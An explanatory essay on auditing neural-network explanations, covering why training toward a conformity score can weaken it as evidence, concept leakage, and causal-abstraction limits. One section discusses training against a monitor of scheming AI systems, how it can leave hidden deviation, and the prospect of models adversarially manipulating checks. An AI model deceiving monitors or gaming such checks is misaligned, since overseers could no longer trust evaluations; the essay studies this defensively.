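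score = log P(data | best-fitting version of the theory) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, so a theory that had many ways to fit the data gets less credit for fitting it well. But when nobody else knows what the theories are or how the scientists built them, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit.

Two networks with identical weights give equally faithful explanations, however they were trained, so an auditor who could judge faithfulness from the weights wouldn't need the training history. Auditors can't yet do this for large networks. They need to know what the training optimised because it affects how often networks with unfaithful explanations pass the checks.

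Steele and Werndl go further in defending accommodation. They are replying to climate scientists who say that data used to calibrate a model, by setting its uncertain quantities, can't also support the model. To show why this is wrong, they compare two general models of how a quantity y changes over time t:

L: y = αt + β + random error

Q: y = αt² + β + random error

Each of α and β can be 1, 2, 3 or 4, so each general model has 16 specific versions. The support for a general model depends on the probability of the data averaged over its versions, weighted by how plausible each one was beforehand. Suppose, again with invented figures, that all 16 versions of each model were equally plausible. Under L, the data have a probability of 0.4 for the best version and almost zero for the others. Under Q, they have a probability of 0.3 for the best version, 0.1 for each of three others, and almost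 zero for the rest. The averages are about 0.025 for L and 0.0375 for Q, so the data favour Q by a ratio of about 1.5, even though the best version of L fits better than the best version of Q. The same data can be used both to compare the models and to choose a version of each, because neither model was certain to fit well on average.

Steele and Werndl find that climate scientists use the same data both to fit models and to judge them. For example, Harvey and Kaufmann compared models that included both natural and human influences on the climate with models that included only human ones. They used past temperatures to estimate the cooling effect of aerosols (small particles in the air), and used the same temperatures to conclude that the models with both influences were better. Steele and Werndl consider this legitimate but warn against counting the same evidence twice. In a later paper,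 *Model-Selection Theory*, they argue that a flat ban on using data for both purposes is too crude.

So an auditor shouldn't dismiss a conformity score just because it was used in training. Geiger and colleagues found that some pairings of variables with neurons did not work, which shows that training could not make a network match any description under any alignment. If faithful networks reach a high score more often than unfaithful ones, a high score is still some evidence of faithfulness after training. But the score alone doesn't show how much more often, so the auditor has to find that out separately.

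### Adjusting the object to fit the theory

In all these examples from science, people adjust a theory without changing the world. A physicist who changes the wavelength in the theory does not change the light. When developers train an explanation into a model, they instead keep the description fixed and change the model it describes.

Training can help the auditor by changing a network so that a false description of it becomes true, whereas rewriting cannot change the fossils. The example therefore allowed training to raise the starting probability from 0.3 to 0.7.

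The other consequence is that the object itself can overfit. In Hitchcock and Sober's case, a theory fits the accidents of the data too closely. Here, a network can be fitted to the accidents of the check if only the parts that affect the score change. In the AND network, changing a single constant would have raised the score to 100%. Astronomy has no similar danger, because scoring an astronomer's predictions doesn't change how the planets move.

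In practice, developers often adjust both the network's weights and the alignment between the network and its description. Geiger and colleagues, for example, searched for an alignment by trial and error, which was accommodation in the usual sense. By Worrall's reasoning, a high score that guided the choice of alignment supports placing the pointer digit in the top-left quadrant, assuming the network uses a pointer at all. That assumption needs other evidence. One way to get it is to freeze the weights and the alignment, then test a consequence of the description that played no part in choosing either.

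Worrall also recognises support from facts that follow naturally from a theory's central idea. Seen from Earth, Mars sometimes appears to reverse its course. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre had to add an extra circle to Mars's orbit to explain this. If both planets circle the Sun, we should expect the reversal whenever the faster Earth overtakes Mars. The closest parallel among the trained networks is ResNet18's score before training on the causal model. Nobody had to build that match in, but a match that comes from the architecture falls well short of showing that the network follows the whole description.

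### Varied evidence and rival explanations

The variety-of-evidence thesis holds that, other things being equal, varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than the same amount of similar evidence. The usual argument is that different methods are unlikely to go wrong together. In the worked example, an unfaithful network has a 4% chance of passing two tests with independent errors (0.2 × 0.2), but a 16% chance if the tests share errors (0.2 × 0.8).

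The thesis has exceptions, as Bovens and Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). They considered investigators who don't know whether their instruments work. Suppose that an interpretability tool has a 25% chance of working, in which case it is always right. Otherwise it is broken, and each time anyone uses it there is a 20% chance that it reports a match, whatever the network is like. An auditor can either use one tool twice or use two separate tools once each. The probabilities of two reported matches are:

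One tool, faithful network: 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2² = 0.28

One tool, unfaithful network: 0.75 × 0.2² = 0.03

Two tools, faithful network: (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2)² = 0.16

Two tools, unfaithful network: (0.75 × 0.2)² = 0.0225

Using the same tool twice gives a ratio of 9.3, compared with 7.1 for two separate tools. A broken tool would rarely report two matches in a row, so two matches from the same tool are evidence that it works.

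This advantage disappears if a broken tool nearly always reports a match. If it does so 90% of the time instead of 20%, the single tool's ratio drops to 1.4 and the two tools' ratio to 1.9. Training towards a match may well create this situation, because it makes a match likely even when the tool can no longer tell faithful networks from unfaithful ones. Repeating the developers' own check is then a poor substitute for using a different one.

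It is still unclear what should count as a different check. *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (Schupbach) argues that independence of errors is the wrong standard for many of the best cases in science. In 1827, for example, the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He tried other pollens to test whether the shape of the grains was responsible, and then inorganic materials, including a fragment of the Sphinx. All the particles kept moving, even the inorganic ones, which ruled out a vital force in living matter. Physicists later concluded that invisible movements within the liquid were pushing the particles.

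Brown's experiments were very similar. Many used the same liquid and the same way of suspending the particles, so a fault in one could easily have affected the rest. According to Schupbach, they were valuable because each could rule out a rival explanation that the earlier ones had not. A new test helps when its result is very likely under the favoured explanation and very unlikely under the rival. How much it helps depends on how plausible the rival still was before the test.

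On this view, a useful test can be almost identical to the one before it. An auditor of the AND network has no new interventions to try, because the updated network already passes every possible one, but can rerun the same interventions and read the output's exact value instead of only its sign. This tests whether the first hidden unit also responds to the second input, a rival explanation that the score doesn't rule out and that is correct in this case.

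Suppose the auditor assigns a probability of 0.91 to a network being faithful, and divides the remaining 0.09 into 0.07 for a side route through the image margin and 0.02 for all other alternatives. A test that rules out only the side route raises the 0.91 to 0.98. A test that rules out only the other alternatives raises it to 0.93, however different its method is from those of earlier tests.

To apply Schupbach's criterion, an auditor must specify the rival explanation. But "unfaithful" covers every way the network could work that doesn't match the description, including ways nobody has thought of. Steele and Werndl call such a hypothesis a catch-all and note that it is hard to say what evidence to expect if it is true. The 20% pass rate in the worked example is an average over many kinds of unfaithful network, so it depends on the mixture.

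Training can therefore weaken a held-out test even if nobody trains on the test or changes it. In the earlier example, a quarter of unfaithful networks had a defect that the test missed 80% of the time. Suppose that training on another check removes many of the easily caught networks, so that half of the remaining unfaithful networks have this defect. The held-out test will then pass 40% of unfaithful networks instead of 20%, and its likelihood ratio will fall from 4.5 to 2.25. If the auditor starts with a probability of 0.7 that the network is faithful, a pass will now raise it to 0.84 instead of 0.91.

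## Why can a network score well on its explanation and still work differently?

The worked figures so far have simply assumed that training helps unfaithful networks pass. The case for expecting this is an application of Goodhart's law, and it has four premises:

1. A network can get a high conformity score without being faithful to its explanation.
2. Training changes the weights to raise the score, and usually task accuracy as well. It doesn't measure faithfulness.
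3. Some changes that raise the score leave the network no more faithful than before.
4. Training makes such changes at least some of the time.

If all this is true, training raises the pass rate of unfaithful networks. Most faithful networks would pass without it, so their pass rate can rise only a little, and the likelihood ratio falls.

A network can score well on an explanation without working the way the explanation describes. *PLOT* (2026), which presents a method for locating a causal model's variables inside a network, notes that high interchange accuracy supports a match on the pairs of inputs tested but does not establish an exact abstraction. The AND network could have reached 100% by changing one constant, with its unwanted cross-weights still in place.

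We need evidence from real networks to show whether training takes such shortcuts, because for some tasks and architectures the easiest way to score well will be to follow the description.

### Which forms of Goodhart's law apply

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as one in which optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial effects. For a trained explanation, the goal is faithfulness and the proxy is the conformity score.

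Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. Suppose a network's score is its faithfulness plus random noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. A developer trains 50 networks without using the description and keeps the one with the highest score. If that score is 4 points above average, the best estimate is that the network's faithfulness is only 2 points above average, because selecting for a high score also selects for noise that raised the score. The effect is fairly mild, since high scorers are still more faithful on average than the rest.

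Extremal effects arise when optimisation pushes a proxy into a range where its usual relationship to the target no longer holds. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low at speeds beyond those it was designed for. Among ordinary networks, one that scores 90% may well match the description more closely than one that scores 80%. But we can infer little from this about the differences between networks that score 99% or 100%, which ordinary training may never produce.

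Both of these effects can occur when a developer only chooses among finished networks. Adding the score to the loss changes the networks themselves, which makes causal effects possible too. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest case, a teacher raises grades by altering them, which does nothing for learning. Changing the constant in the AND network is the same kind of manipulation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a less blatant case involving a reward model, a network trained to predict how highly people would rate an answer. If informative answers tend to be long, the reward model may learn to give long answers higher scores, and optimising for those scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

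Adversarial effects require another agent with different goals. In principle, that agent could be the network, if it were capable enough to manipulate the check deliberately. The small networks discussed here certainly could not do this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes its own models as too weak for it too, but calls it entirely plausible that later systems would manage it. The agent can also be a developer. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people responded by breeding them. Similarly, if customers or regulators reward a high conformity score, a developer has a reason to choose easy test pairs or a description so loose that almost any network matches it.

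El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is very large. An auditor who sees only scores can't observe that gap.

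### What happens when training removes the visible failures

The post *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* applies a simple model of the effect of training to AI systems that deceive their developers and a monitor that catches only some of them. The same arithmetic works for explanations.

Suppose that a network can be faithful (F), visibly deviant (V) or undetectably deviant (H, for hidden). Both kinds of deviant network work differently from the description, but the visible ones get a low score and the hidden ones get a high score. Without training towards the explanation, the probabilities of F, V and H are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Now suppose that training acts as a perfect filter on V, meaning that it eliminates the visibly deviant networks and does nothing to favour F over H. The probabilities become:

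P(F after training) = 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1) = 0.857

P(H after training) = 0.1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1) = 0.143

The developer is now more likely to get a faithful network, but also more likely to get one whose deviation the score can't reveal.

Real training may favour one of the two. Let R be the number by which training multiplies the ratio of F to H. Once V is gone,

P(H after training) = P(H) ÷ (P(H) + R × P(F))

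This is no larger than P(H) if the denominator is at least 1. Because P(F), P(V) and P(H) add up to 1, the condition is

R × P(F) ≥ P(F) + P(V), or R ≥ 1 + P(V) ÷ P(F)

In the example, R must be at least 1 + 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. To see how demanding this is, suppose that training leaves the faithful and hidden networks as they are and turns each visibly deviant network into one or the other:

| Share of visibly deviant networks that become faithful | P(F) after | P(H) after | R |
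|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.900 | 0.100 | 1.5 |
| Six in seven | 0.857 | 0.143 | 1 |
| Half | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.5 |
| None | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.25 |

On this assumption, the probability of hidden deviation stays at 0.1 only if training makes every visibly deviant network faithful. The required R also rises with the number of visible failures. If the starting probabilities were 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, R would have to be at least 3. The post calls this counterintuitive, because more failures also give the training more examples to correct.

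For some decisions, 1.5 is too strict a standard. It compares training on the score with doing nothing about the visibly deviant networks, but a developer could instead test networks without training on the score, discard the failures and start again. A commenter on the post points out that restarting this way is a perfect filter if the attempts are independent. This gives 0.857 and 0.143, the same as R = 1. A developer who can restart should therefore prefer training on the score only if R is above 1, which in the table means making more than six in seven of the visibly deviant networks faithful.

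Neither standard is much use without an estimate of R, and the score can't provide one because faithful and hidden networks both score well. The post proposes building several monitors that seem to have uncorrelated errors, training against some and evaluating with the others, though it concedes that the result might not hold in situations nobody measured. A critic in the comments replies that this shows R can't currently be estimated, because developers don't have enough uncorrelated monitors, and probes and other interpretability tools aren't good enough to make up for the shortage. The critic also says that training against a monitor destroys it as a measuring device, and that organisations have an incentive to declare success whether or not they have achieved it. The post's author answers that training is still reasonable for failures that are frequent and individually minor.

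The objection is serious for large models, where a second explanation method might help only if its errors differ from those of the first. On simpler tasks, researchers can avoid it by designing the task so that a faithful network would lack a particular piece of information, then checking whether the trained network has it. Most of this work concerns concept bottleneck models.

### Concept leakage

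The explanation trained into a concept bottleneck model is that the input affects the answer only through the named concepts. Concept leakage occurs when the concept values also carry other information. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts. If the model reports the probability of a high-grade tumour, 0.91 and 0.97 both mean "yes", so the difference between them can encode something else. A doctor who corrected the tumour grade would then also change this hidden information without knowing it was there.

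*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* tested for this by training models to grade arthritis from knee X-rays using only one of ten clinical concepts at a time. It compared each model with an oracle that predicted the grade from the true value of the same concept. The oracle's error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 across the concepts. Jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 that joint training achieved with all ten concepts, so the supposed concept must have carried other information about the grade. With sequential and independent training, which fit the concept predictor without using the grade, the errors stayed within 0.09 of the oracle's.

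These results suggested that joint training caused the leakage, but Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found it with sequential training too. They trained a model to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", and removed every 4 and 5 from the data. The true value of both concepts was "no" for every image, so the concepts could not help and accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

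Nobody had trained the concept predictor to recognise odd numbers, but its predicted probability that an image is a 4 depends on how far the image is from the boundary between 4s and other digits. That probability therefore reflects the image's general appearance, which happens to carry information about whether the digit is odd. This kind of leakage can occur even when training doesn't reward the concept predictor for encoding extra information, because the second part of the model can use any information in the values it receives.

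Mahinpei and colleagues also tested a task of predicting whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive. They gave a jointly trained model concepts for only two of the numbers. The answer is certain when those two have the same sign, and otherwise both answers are equally likely. An ordinary classifier using the true concepts scored 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The concept model scored 0.999, so it must have obtained information about the third number. Each of its two concept values predicted that number's sign with a score of about 0.75. Adding an unlabelled unit to hold the missing information did not reliably keep it out of the labelled ones. In another experiment, training the concept representations to be uncorrelated did not prevent leakage either.

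A high concept score doesn't rule out leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models with almost identical concept and task accuracy. They replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones and measured how far task accuracy fell below the best that the true concepts allowed. In one pair, both models had perfect concept and task accuracy, yet the shortfall was zero for one and 67 percentage points for the other. In two more pairs, one model again had no shortfall, while its counterpart fell short by 30 points in the first pair and 14 in the second. The researchers chose these pairs for their matching scores, so the comparison shows that concept accuracy can miss severe leakage but not how often it does.

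To measure leakage directly, Parisini and colleagues use mutual information, written I, which is the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For each concept they calculate

leakage = max( 0, [ I(predicted concept; answer) − I(true concept; answer) ] ÷ H(answer) )

where H is the total uncertainty about the answer. A positive value means that the predicted concept says more about the answer than the real concept does.

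Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, took a different approach. They left some relevant features out of the concept list and measured how much the network's concept layer reduced uncertainty about those features, beyond what the true concepts already revealed. They compared an ordinary network, a concept bottleneck model, and a version with an added penalty for storing anything except the concepts:

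| Dataset | Ordinary network | Concept bottleneck | With strongest penalty | Concept accuracy of the bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects) | 35.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Shapes3D (shapes in a room) | 45.5% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday images) | 19.8% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 84.8% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 96.3% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 98.1% |

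On MPI3D, the model had to name an object's shape, and the concept list omitted the object's horizontal position. The bottleneck model named the shape correctly 99.9% of the time. With the strongest penalty, leakage disappeared and task accuracy fell to 24.9%, roughly what the listed concepts could support. Both models predicted those concepts with 100% accuracy. A perfect concept score is therefore equally likely with heavy leakage or with none, a likelihood ratio of 1.

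### When leakage is small, and when it may be harmless

Leakage can be slight. In the same table, it was only 3.8% on the bird photographs and 1.4% on the animals. Concept training did little to keep it low, though, because ordinary networks had almost identical figures. Perhaps the listed concepts already contained most of the information about the omitted ones.

Another way to look for leakage is to round each concept to yes or no. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) did this with bird photographs and measured how much accuracy a simple classifier lost in naming the species. Accuracy fell by 0.58 percentage points when the concept labels were set by species, and by 5.11 points when they were set for each photograph. Some of that loss may not be due to leakage, since rounding also discards the model's genuine uncertainty about whether a feature is present.

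Rounding each concept's probability to a yes or no can also reduce leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested models on two datasets whose concepts were useless for the task. Models that passed on probabilities still reached high accuracy, but accuracy fell to about 50% when they passed on only a yes or no. Parisini and colleagues likewise found leakage close to zero in independently trained models with yes-or-no concepts. Rounding may not work for long concept lists, because Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount of information about an image.

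Without rounding, leakage depends on the training setup. According to Parisini and colleagues, it grows when the concept loss has a low weight, but raising the weight never removes it completely. Leaving out necessary concepts increased leakage in 14 of the 15 types of model they tested, and making the second part of the model too simple for the task increased it in 7 of 9. In each case, the model can gain accuracy by passing along information that the description omits. Leakage is therefore much less of a concern for a developer with a complete concept list and a suitable architecture.

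It is hard to say how common leakage is in practice. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* that estimates can depend on the classifier used to measure it. The evidence also comes from a narrow range of data. Of the 123 papers on concept models that Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *Measuring What Matters*, 72 used the same bird dataset, which has noisy and missing concept labels.

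Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that leakage is not always a fault, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete and a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. He calls leakage benign if the extra information stays separate from the part of the model that people change when they correct a concept. To encourage this, he adds a loss that rewards right answers when the true concepts replace the predicted ones.

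He tested the idea on bird identification with only 22 concepts, comparing an independently trained model with one that had 500 extra unlabelled units beside the concepts. Both models predicted the concepts about equally well, scoring 93.9 and 93.7 out of 100. The model with extra units named the right species 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for the other, and it responded better to corrections. The two models shared an average of 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species, about as many as two independent models trained from different random starting points. Without the added loss, the overlap was 2.0.

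These are good reasons to prefer the leaky model as a tool. A user can correct its concepts, and it appears to use them in much the same way as the simpler model. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that, by standard measures, well-trained leaky models are not clearly less interpretable. The same figures could still concern an auditor, because the description "the answer depends on these 22 concepts" is false of the leaky model, and its concept score barely reflects this. Leakage can be harmless to a user correcting the model's mistakes but still matter to an auditor who needs to know that nothing else affects the output.

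A good response to corrections is also less informative once a model has been trained to produce it. Parisini and colleagues treat a poor response as a sure sign of leakage, but they warn that a good one doesn't rule it out. They studied concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a list of numbers and are trained with corrections. These models often respond well to corrections while storing a lot of extra information about the answer.

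### Neurons outside the described circuit

Leakage hides information inside the parts that the explanation names. Information can also travel through parts that the explanation doesn't name, as it did in the small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained without their strictness loss. Swapping the aligned parts gave the results expected from the intended program, but Gupta and colleagues concluded that these networks did not correctly implement the intended circuits.

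In the selection model's terms, these networks were undetectably deviant under the ordinary interchange score but visibly deviant under the strict one, so whether a deviation is hidden depends on which tests the auditor runs.

The strictness loss was designed to stop parts outside the circuit from affecting the network's answers, and it largely succeeded. In 12 of the 16 main networks, swapping any single part outside the circuit had no measurable effect on the answers, and the effects in the other four were small. This is strong evidence against the view that closing one gap between a network and its explanation always opens another of the same size.

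Removing all the outside parts together was more disruptive, and accuracy fell sharply in some tasks, especially those with numerical answers. In one of these, the altered network came within 0.1 of the original output on 28.9% of inputs and within 0.25 on 84.1%. The drop means that the described circuit couldn't always do the task alone. But Gupta and colleagues caution that changing so many parts at once can put a network into states it never normally enters, so the drop doesn't prove that the outside parts were doing any of the task.

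Explanations that nobody trained into a model can have the same defect. Gupta and colleagues also examined GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Other researchers had found a circuit in it that works out which person in a sentence receives something. Across 10,000 examples, some parts outside that circuit affected the answer more than some parts inside it. Swapping one component in the first layer, which the original study had not examined, changed the answer 99.9% of the time.

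## Does building a model to a description count as evidence about it?

We often know how something works because we know how someone made it. A programmer who has a program's source code and a reliable compiler doesn't need to take the compiled version apart to learn what it does. The same is nearly true of a few neural networks. Tracr, for example, writes a program directly into a transformer's weights, so anyone who trusts Tracr has good reason to believe that the program describes how the transformer works, even before testing it.

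Training is less reliable, since an optimiser may take shortcuts, but it does search for a network that fits the description. Madsen and colleagues argue that this is an advantage over post-hoc explanation. Networks that perform equally well can work very differently inside, and nothing in ordinary training favours one that people can describe. Even an accurate post-hoc explanation of one network may be wrong about the next network trained the same way. Training towards a fixed list of concepts still gives different weights each time, but auditors can look for the same variables in the same place.

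Results from the digit-pointer task support this argument. Geiger and colleagues trained one network with swaps between positions and another with swaps within the same position only. Both then faced grids made up of digit combinations that were missing from the training grids:

| Measure | With swaps between positions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange accuracy, training grids | 99.00% | 99.47% |
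| Interchange accuracy, new combinations | 94.85% | 16.88% |
| Correct answers, new combinations | 93.93% | 0.09% |

An auditor who saw only the scores on training grids would have slightly preferred the network that failed. Knowing how each network was built would have been more useful than the scores. For example, the training grids never have a 2 at the top right, but swapping states between positions can put the state for a 2 there, so the first network had probably been trained on the missing combinations.

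Knowing that a model was built to a description should raise the auditor's starting probability that the description is faithful, but the auditor should count this knowledge only once. How much to raise the probability depends on the method's track record. If thorough examination had found 14 of 20 similar networks faithful to their descriptions, 0.7 would be a reasonable starting probability. But compiling such a record requires another way to establish faithfulness, which researchers have for very small networks but not for large ones.

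### What a loss of zero proves

Interchange intervention training also comes with a theorem, which seems to offer more than a good track record. Geiger and colleagues prove that if the interchange loss is zero over all pairs of inputs, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network. They assume that the loss for a pair is never negative, and that it is zero only if the network gives the causal model's answer. The proof has three steps:

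1. Suppose that Σ Loss( C(b; V←s), N(b; Π(V)←s) ) = 0, where the sum covers every base b and source s.
2. No term is negative, so every term must be zero.
3. Therefore C(b; V←s) = κ(N(b; Π(V)←s)) for every pair, which is the definition of causal abstraction under the alignment Π.

The proof is short because the conclusion nearly restates the premise. A loss of zero and causal abstraction both mean that every swap gives the right answer. The theorem is therefore only as useful to an auditor as the definition of causal abstraction. Geiger and colleagues consider a causal model that is an abstraction of a network to be a faithful interpretation of it.

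The theorem also needs conditions that real training doesn't meet. It covers all pairs of inputs, and the digit-pointer task has about 1.7 × 10³⁸ of them. If an auditor tries 10,000 random pairs and every swap succeeds, the failure rate is probably below 0.03%, but that still allows up to about 5 × 10³⁴ failures.

The loss must also be exactly zero. For the digit-pointer task, the loss on each pair is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. This is zero only if p is exactly 1, and a network of this type never assigns a probability of exactly 1. Fortunately, a small loss still limits the number of failures. The network can give a wrong answer only if p is at most ½, in which case the pair adds at least log 2, or about 0.69, to the loss. It follows that

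share of swaps that fail ≤ average loss ÷ 0.69

An average loss of 0.01 over all pairs would therefore mean that at most 1.4% of swaps fail. That is good evidence of an approximate match, but much weaker evidence against a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, because rare failures hardly affect an average.

Even at a loss of zero, the result would have two further limits. It would hold only for the alignment the developer chose, and in a separate navigation task Geiger and colleagues found that this choice substantially affected how well the network performed and generalised. It would also cover only swaps of the aligned parts, one variable at a time, so it wouldn't cover replacing the pointer and another digit together with states from two different grids. Because it also leaves out neurons outside the alignment, the theorem at best supports the claim about steps, not the claim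 that nothing else affects the output.

### Putting the explanation in the computation

Architecture can provide firmer guarantees than a loss, because a property of the architecture holds whatever weights training finds. Madsen and colleagues try to use this in Steerling-8B, the language model with a concept layer. They call a model inherently interpretable if it meets five conditions, which depend on architecture to different degrees:

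| Condition | Requirement | Basis in Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation lie on the path to the output | Architecture |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of an intervention within a set tolerance | Architecture for changes in the concept layer; experiments for changes in earlier layers |
| Validity | Training included the kinds of altered state that the interventions create | Choice of training examples |
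| Interpretation | The human descriptions match what the variables encode | Training, then measurement |
| Coverage | The variables account for at least a set share of the prediction | Training, then measurement |

Agreement compares two changes in a logit, the raw score that the model gives to a possible next word or word fragment. One is the change that the explanation predicts, and the other is the change that actually occurs when someone intervenes. The condition is

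| observed change − predicted change | ≤ ξ

where ξ is the tolerance. To meet it, Steerling-8B splits the activations h that enter its output layer into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k combines the activations of 33,732 named concepts, and u combines those of 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learns for itself. The residual ε is the remainder, h − k − u. The output layer is linear, so each logit splits into the same three parts. Changing one concept's value while holding everything else in the layer fixed therefore changes the logit by exactly the predicted amount. An auditor can confirm from the architecture alone that ξ is zero for these interventions.

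This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the residual makes up any difference. Suppose a logit of 5 consists of 0.5 from named concepts, 4 from unnamed ones and 0.5 from the residual. If someone assigned random values to the concepts and recalculated the residual, the three parts would still add up to 5, even though the concepts would mean nothing. Whether the concepts are useful therefore depends on training. To make them more useful, Madsen and colleagues randomly remove parts of the residual during training and train the unnamed concepts to represent whatever the named ones miss.

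The researchers measure success by concept contribution, the share of each logit that comes from concepts, ignoring plus and minus signs. It was 0.851 after the main stage of training, 0.876 after a shorter second stage, and 0.893 after the model learned to follow instructions. These figures combine named and unnamed concepts, so in the example above, concept contribution would be 0.9 even though the named concepts supply only a tenth of the logit. An auditor who wants a human-readable explanation needs the figure for named concepts alone. The researchers note that deleting the residual would automatically raise concept contribution to 1, but they kept the residual because small test models performed noticeably worse without it.

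The exact split doesn't rule out concept leakage either. A "sports" concept, for example, might also encode gender. To check the concepts' names, Madsen and colleagues had a language model rate how well each name matched the words its concept most strongly promotes. The average rating after the main stage was 3.73 out of 5. This is some of their best evidence, because no part of the loss had directly rewarded this match. Later ratings were slightly higher, at 3.77 and 3.81, but by then the researchers had trained the model to produce a concept's characteristic words when they activated that concept.

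People also rated concept names without knowing where the names came from. The names in the library averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written and 2.72 for similar but incorrect names. This is good evidence that people can understand the library, but it is not evidence about Steerling-8B's internal workings, because the raters judged the names against words from the training data that were typical of the labelled text.

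Interventions in earlier layers were a harder test, since the exact guarantee doesn't apply there. After the main training stage, the researchers added a concept's direction to the activations in several layers and scored how clearly the concept appeared in the resulting text. Across 72 random concepts, the average score rose from 0.03 to 1.07 out of 2. Naming and describing the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and produced more fluent text. But roughly a third of the concepts, apparently the less common ones, never became active in the concept layer, however strong the intervention. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to a failure of validity, since the model had never encountered such interventions in training.

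They responded by training the model on interventions, with a loss that rewarded it for activating the concept and favouring the concept's characteristic words. The average score rose to 1.25 by the end of the second stage. A smaller trial suggests that most of this gain came from the other training in that stage, and that training on interventions mainly made the text more fluent. The change helps users who want to control the model, but it is a drawback for auditors because a test that had exposed a real gap between the design and the model became a training target.

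A single concept layer just before the output leaves most of the computation unexplained. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe inherent interpretability as a guarantee about particular questions, not about every neuron. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, wants models to have several readable checkpoints during the computation. An architecture has what he calls generative interpretability if it produces intermediate values that people can understand without extra tools, and changing these values changes the later computation. In his example, a model that handles refund requests has a checkpoint for the refund amount, which the company can inspect and correct before the model acts.

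Yang argues that one checkpoint shows only one moment in a computation with many steps, so an auditor can't tell which step caused a bad output. He also thinks making every part of a network readable would go too far. Networks represent far more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the concepts overlap, and they would lose much of this capacity if each direction had to have a single meaning. He proposes combining neural networks with explicit symbols. In the existing system NLProlog, for example, the steps of a proof are readable, but the judgements of similarity within each step are not.

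The proposal includes no experiments, and Yang lists major obstacles, including the lack of a set of symbols broad enough for a general-purpose language model. Even if someone built such a model, its architecture would guarantee only part of the explanation. It could ensure that later steps use a checkpoint, but not that the checkpoint means what its label suggests. The refund amount is a favourable case because the company pays whatever number appears there, but a checkpoint labelled "eligible for a refund" might reflect how angry the customer sounds. Later steps might also use the customer's message directly, unless the architecture blocks every path around the checkpoint.

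### When any network can match any description

The case for construction has so far assumed that a perfect match under interchange interventions would tell us something about the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that this depends on the map between the network and the description. A map converts the activations into new coordinates before a swap and converts them back afterwards. The simplest map leaves the activations unchanged, a linear map can rotate them, and a non-linear map can itself be a neural network.

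Sutter and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task, if the map between them can be arbitrarily complex. The possible inputs must be countable, as digital images and text are. Every layer must keep enough information to tell all inputs apart and, for each possible output, must have some state that leads to it. The network must have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables. The researchers think these assumptions are usually reasonable, though they admit some networks violate them.

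To see why the result holds, suppose a digit-pointer network has memorised a huge table of answers. Its activations differ for every grid, so a sufficiently complex map could work out all four digits from them. The map could then, in effect, apply the pointer rule and choose new activations that make the rest of the network give the required answer. Every swap would succeed even though only the map was following the rule.

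Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". They compared language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters with a simple algorithm that checks the order of the names. With a non-linear map, interchange accuracy reached 100% even for models with random weights, which had learned nothing. On another task, small networks with random weights scored over 80%. A check that untrained networks pass this easily has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

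An obvious reply is to restrict the map, and the experiments partly support this. With a linear map, the 410-million-parameter model came close to a perfect score only once it was fully trained, and its score roughly followed its ability to do the task. Testing on new data can also reveal that a map is too flexible. A non-linear map fitted on one set of names had low accuracy on a different set. The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. For one algorithm, even the non-linear map never did much better than 50%.

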